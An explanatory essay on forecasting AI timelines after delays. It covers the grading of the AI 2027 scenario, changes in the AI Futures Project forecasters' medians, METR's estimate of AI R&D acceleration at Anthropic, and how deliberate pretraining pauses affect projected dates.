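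The cause of a delay matters more than its size. A strike at a supplier gives the planner no reason to change the estimate for the software stage. But if a stage ran late because the estimator was optimistic, the estimator probably underestimated every stage, so the planner should lengthen all the remaining estimates. Trietsch and Baker found that each project in their records had its own overall pace, so lengthening the remaining estimates somewhat after a delay is a sensible default for ordinary projects.

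A forecaster with a Monte Carlo simulation can make both corrections at once by discarding runs that contradict what has happened so far. If the first of the five stages is still unfinished after two years, the forecaster keeps only the 24% of runs in which it lasted longer than that. With a correlation of 0.5, later stages in those runs typically take nearly twice their original medians. The multiplier would be 1.41 if the first stage had finished at exactly two years, but it is larger here because an unfinished stage may run well past that point.

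### Grading AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario gave dated figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power, so actual progress could be compared with it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data suggested 75%, and in August the group gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

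These percentages average very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the scenario predicted that AI would go from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, while the scenario predicted that a leading company would be worth that much in June. For METR's time horizons, the pace was either 104% or 66% of the prediction, depending on whether the graders used a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model or the curve originally published, which contained an error.

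Dividing the remaining time by such a pace assumes that the rest of the scenario will run just as slowly. The alternative is to treat the delay so far as a one-off and add it to the scenario's dates. By August 2026, 16 months after publication, a world running at 75% of the scenario's pace had covered 12 months of it and was four months late. The next table shows both methods, counting from April 2025. It puts the automation of coding in January 2027 and superintelligence in December 2027, which closely matches the group's own conversions.

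| Pace so far | Coding automated, delay added | Coding automated, remaining time stretched | Superintelligence, delay added | Superintelligence, remaining time stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | July 2027 | March 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 75% | May 2027 | August 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| 90% | February 2027 | March 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 |

The methods differ little for a nearby milestone at a pace close to 100%, but by more than a year for superintelligence at 60%.

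Stretching the forecast to fit progress at 65% of the predicted pace put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. When they allowed for this with their model, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI's help with research could make the takeoff earlier.

The average also weights all the measures equally, though some are more relevant to the later stages than others. A company's valuation is probably weak evidence of how quickly AI will learn to do research. The most relevant measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, was much further behind than the rest in August, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

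### Medians that moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project has published the history of its two main forecasters' median dates for artificial general intelligence.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

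The passage of time explains little of how far the forecasts moved during 2025. If Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast of the time remaining until artificial general intelligence had been lognormal with a sigma of 1, nine months without it would have moved his median about four months later. His median actually moved about 29 months later. In November he said that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 because of corrections to the group's model and "downlift", the finding that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to 2035 after seeing early results from the replacement model.

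The forecasts began moving earlier in the new year. On 2 April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. They had shortened their estimates of the doubling time and added results from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. The medians moved slightly earlier again in August. From then on, the group forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as was technically feasible.

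Other forecasters had also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. A correction factor therefore applies only to the group of forecasters it was derived from, and applying the leaders' factor to the superforecasters would have made their forecasts worse.

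### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

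The size of the speedup is uncertain. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised a benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models only, a reader could still see a single jump followed by the old trend.

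METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The speedup may have begun before the August grading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

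Lifland and colleagues took the 80% to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put this speedup five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the scenario had looked 10% to 30% too fast on average across its measures, and much more than that on research speedup. Applying a single pace to every measure could not have predicted that research speedup would move from well behind the scenario to ahead of it.

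Even the most aggressive of the group's August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. The group then correctly updated its simulation by keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The dates were later when the runs also had to show a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because this excluded runs in which progress had been speeding up more sharply. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

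If, for instance, fewer than 200 of 5,000 runs remain, all with unusual settings, the error may lie in the model rather than in an unlucky draw of its settings. The group looked for flaws in the model and reached no strong conclusions. Several methods agree on 2027, which is somewhat reassuring, but most of them start from the same evidence about Anthropic.

### Does faster AI research bring the later stages forward?

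Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic has sped up but objects to carrying the speedup into the next stage. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but people who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think the later step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, depends on something else, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR's evidence cannot show whether they are right, but if they are, the stages are close to independent, and a fast first stage brings the end date forward only by the time it saved.

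His other objections concern the cause of the speedup. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, one model he cites implies progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power, so he thinks the two causes are about equally important.

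The dispute is about how much AI speeds up individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers this speedup from the doubled pace. Training compute also contributes to capability, so software alone must be improving roughly two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so she puts today's speedup at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times in informal polls.

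Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible. He calculates that a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he converts to a speedup of about 1.3. The comparison is looser than he suggests, because OpenAI asked about going back from the newest models to GPT-5.2, not about working without AI. It is still a reason to distrust the polls, and a forecaster who gives them less weight should expect less acceleration in the stages ahead.

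### A six-week delay that costs two or three days

Companies can also delay a stage deliberately. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining (the long first phase of training) for its next model until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

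The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project estimated the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

Anthropic recovers most of the six weeks because its staff keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given during those weeks. If that model would have made research 7% faster, the company loses about three days of work at the current pace by going without it for 42 days. If research later runs twice as fast, the company makes up that work in a day and a half.

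In PERT terms, pretraining has slack as long as other useful work can fill the time. A delay in one step pushes back the end date by the full amount when everything else has to wait for that step, as it would if Anthropic had also stopped its research, or if the delayed run were the last step before the dangerous capability.

Rules that repeat a delay have larger effects. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, as an experiment. Lifland projects that continuing this throughout the takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, the projected delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months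 for white-collar work. These are medians of wide distributions, from a group whose model had just failed to predict the pace at Anthropic.

An early finish also does not always bring the next stage forward. If the next training run needs a data centre that opens in January, having the algorithms ready in November instead of December does not make the run start sooner.
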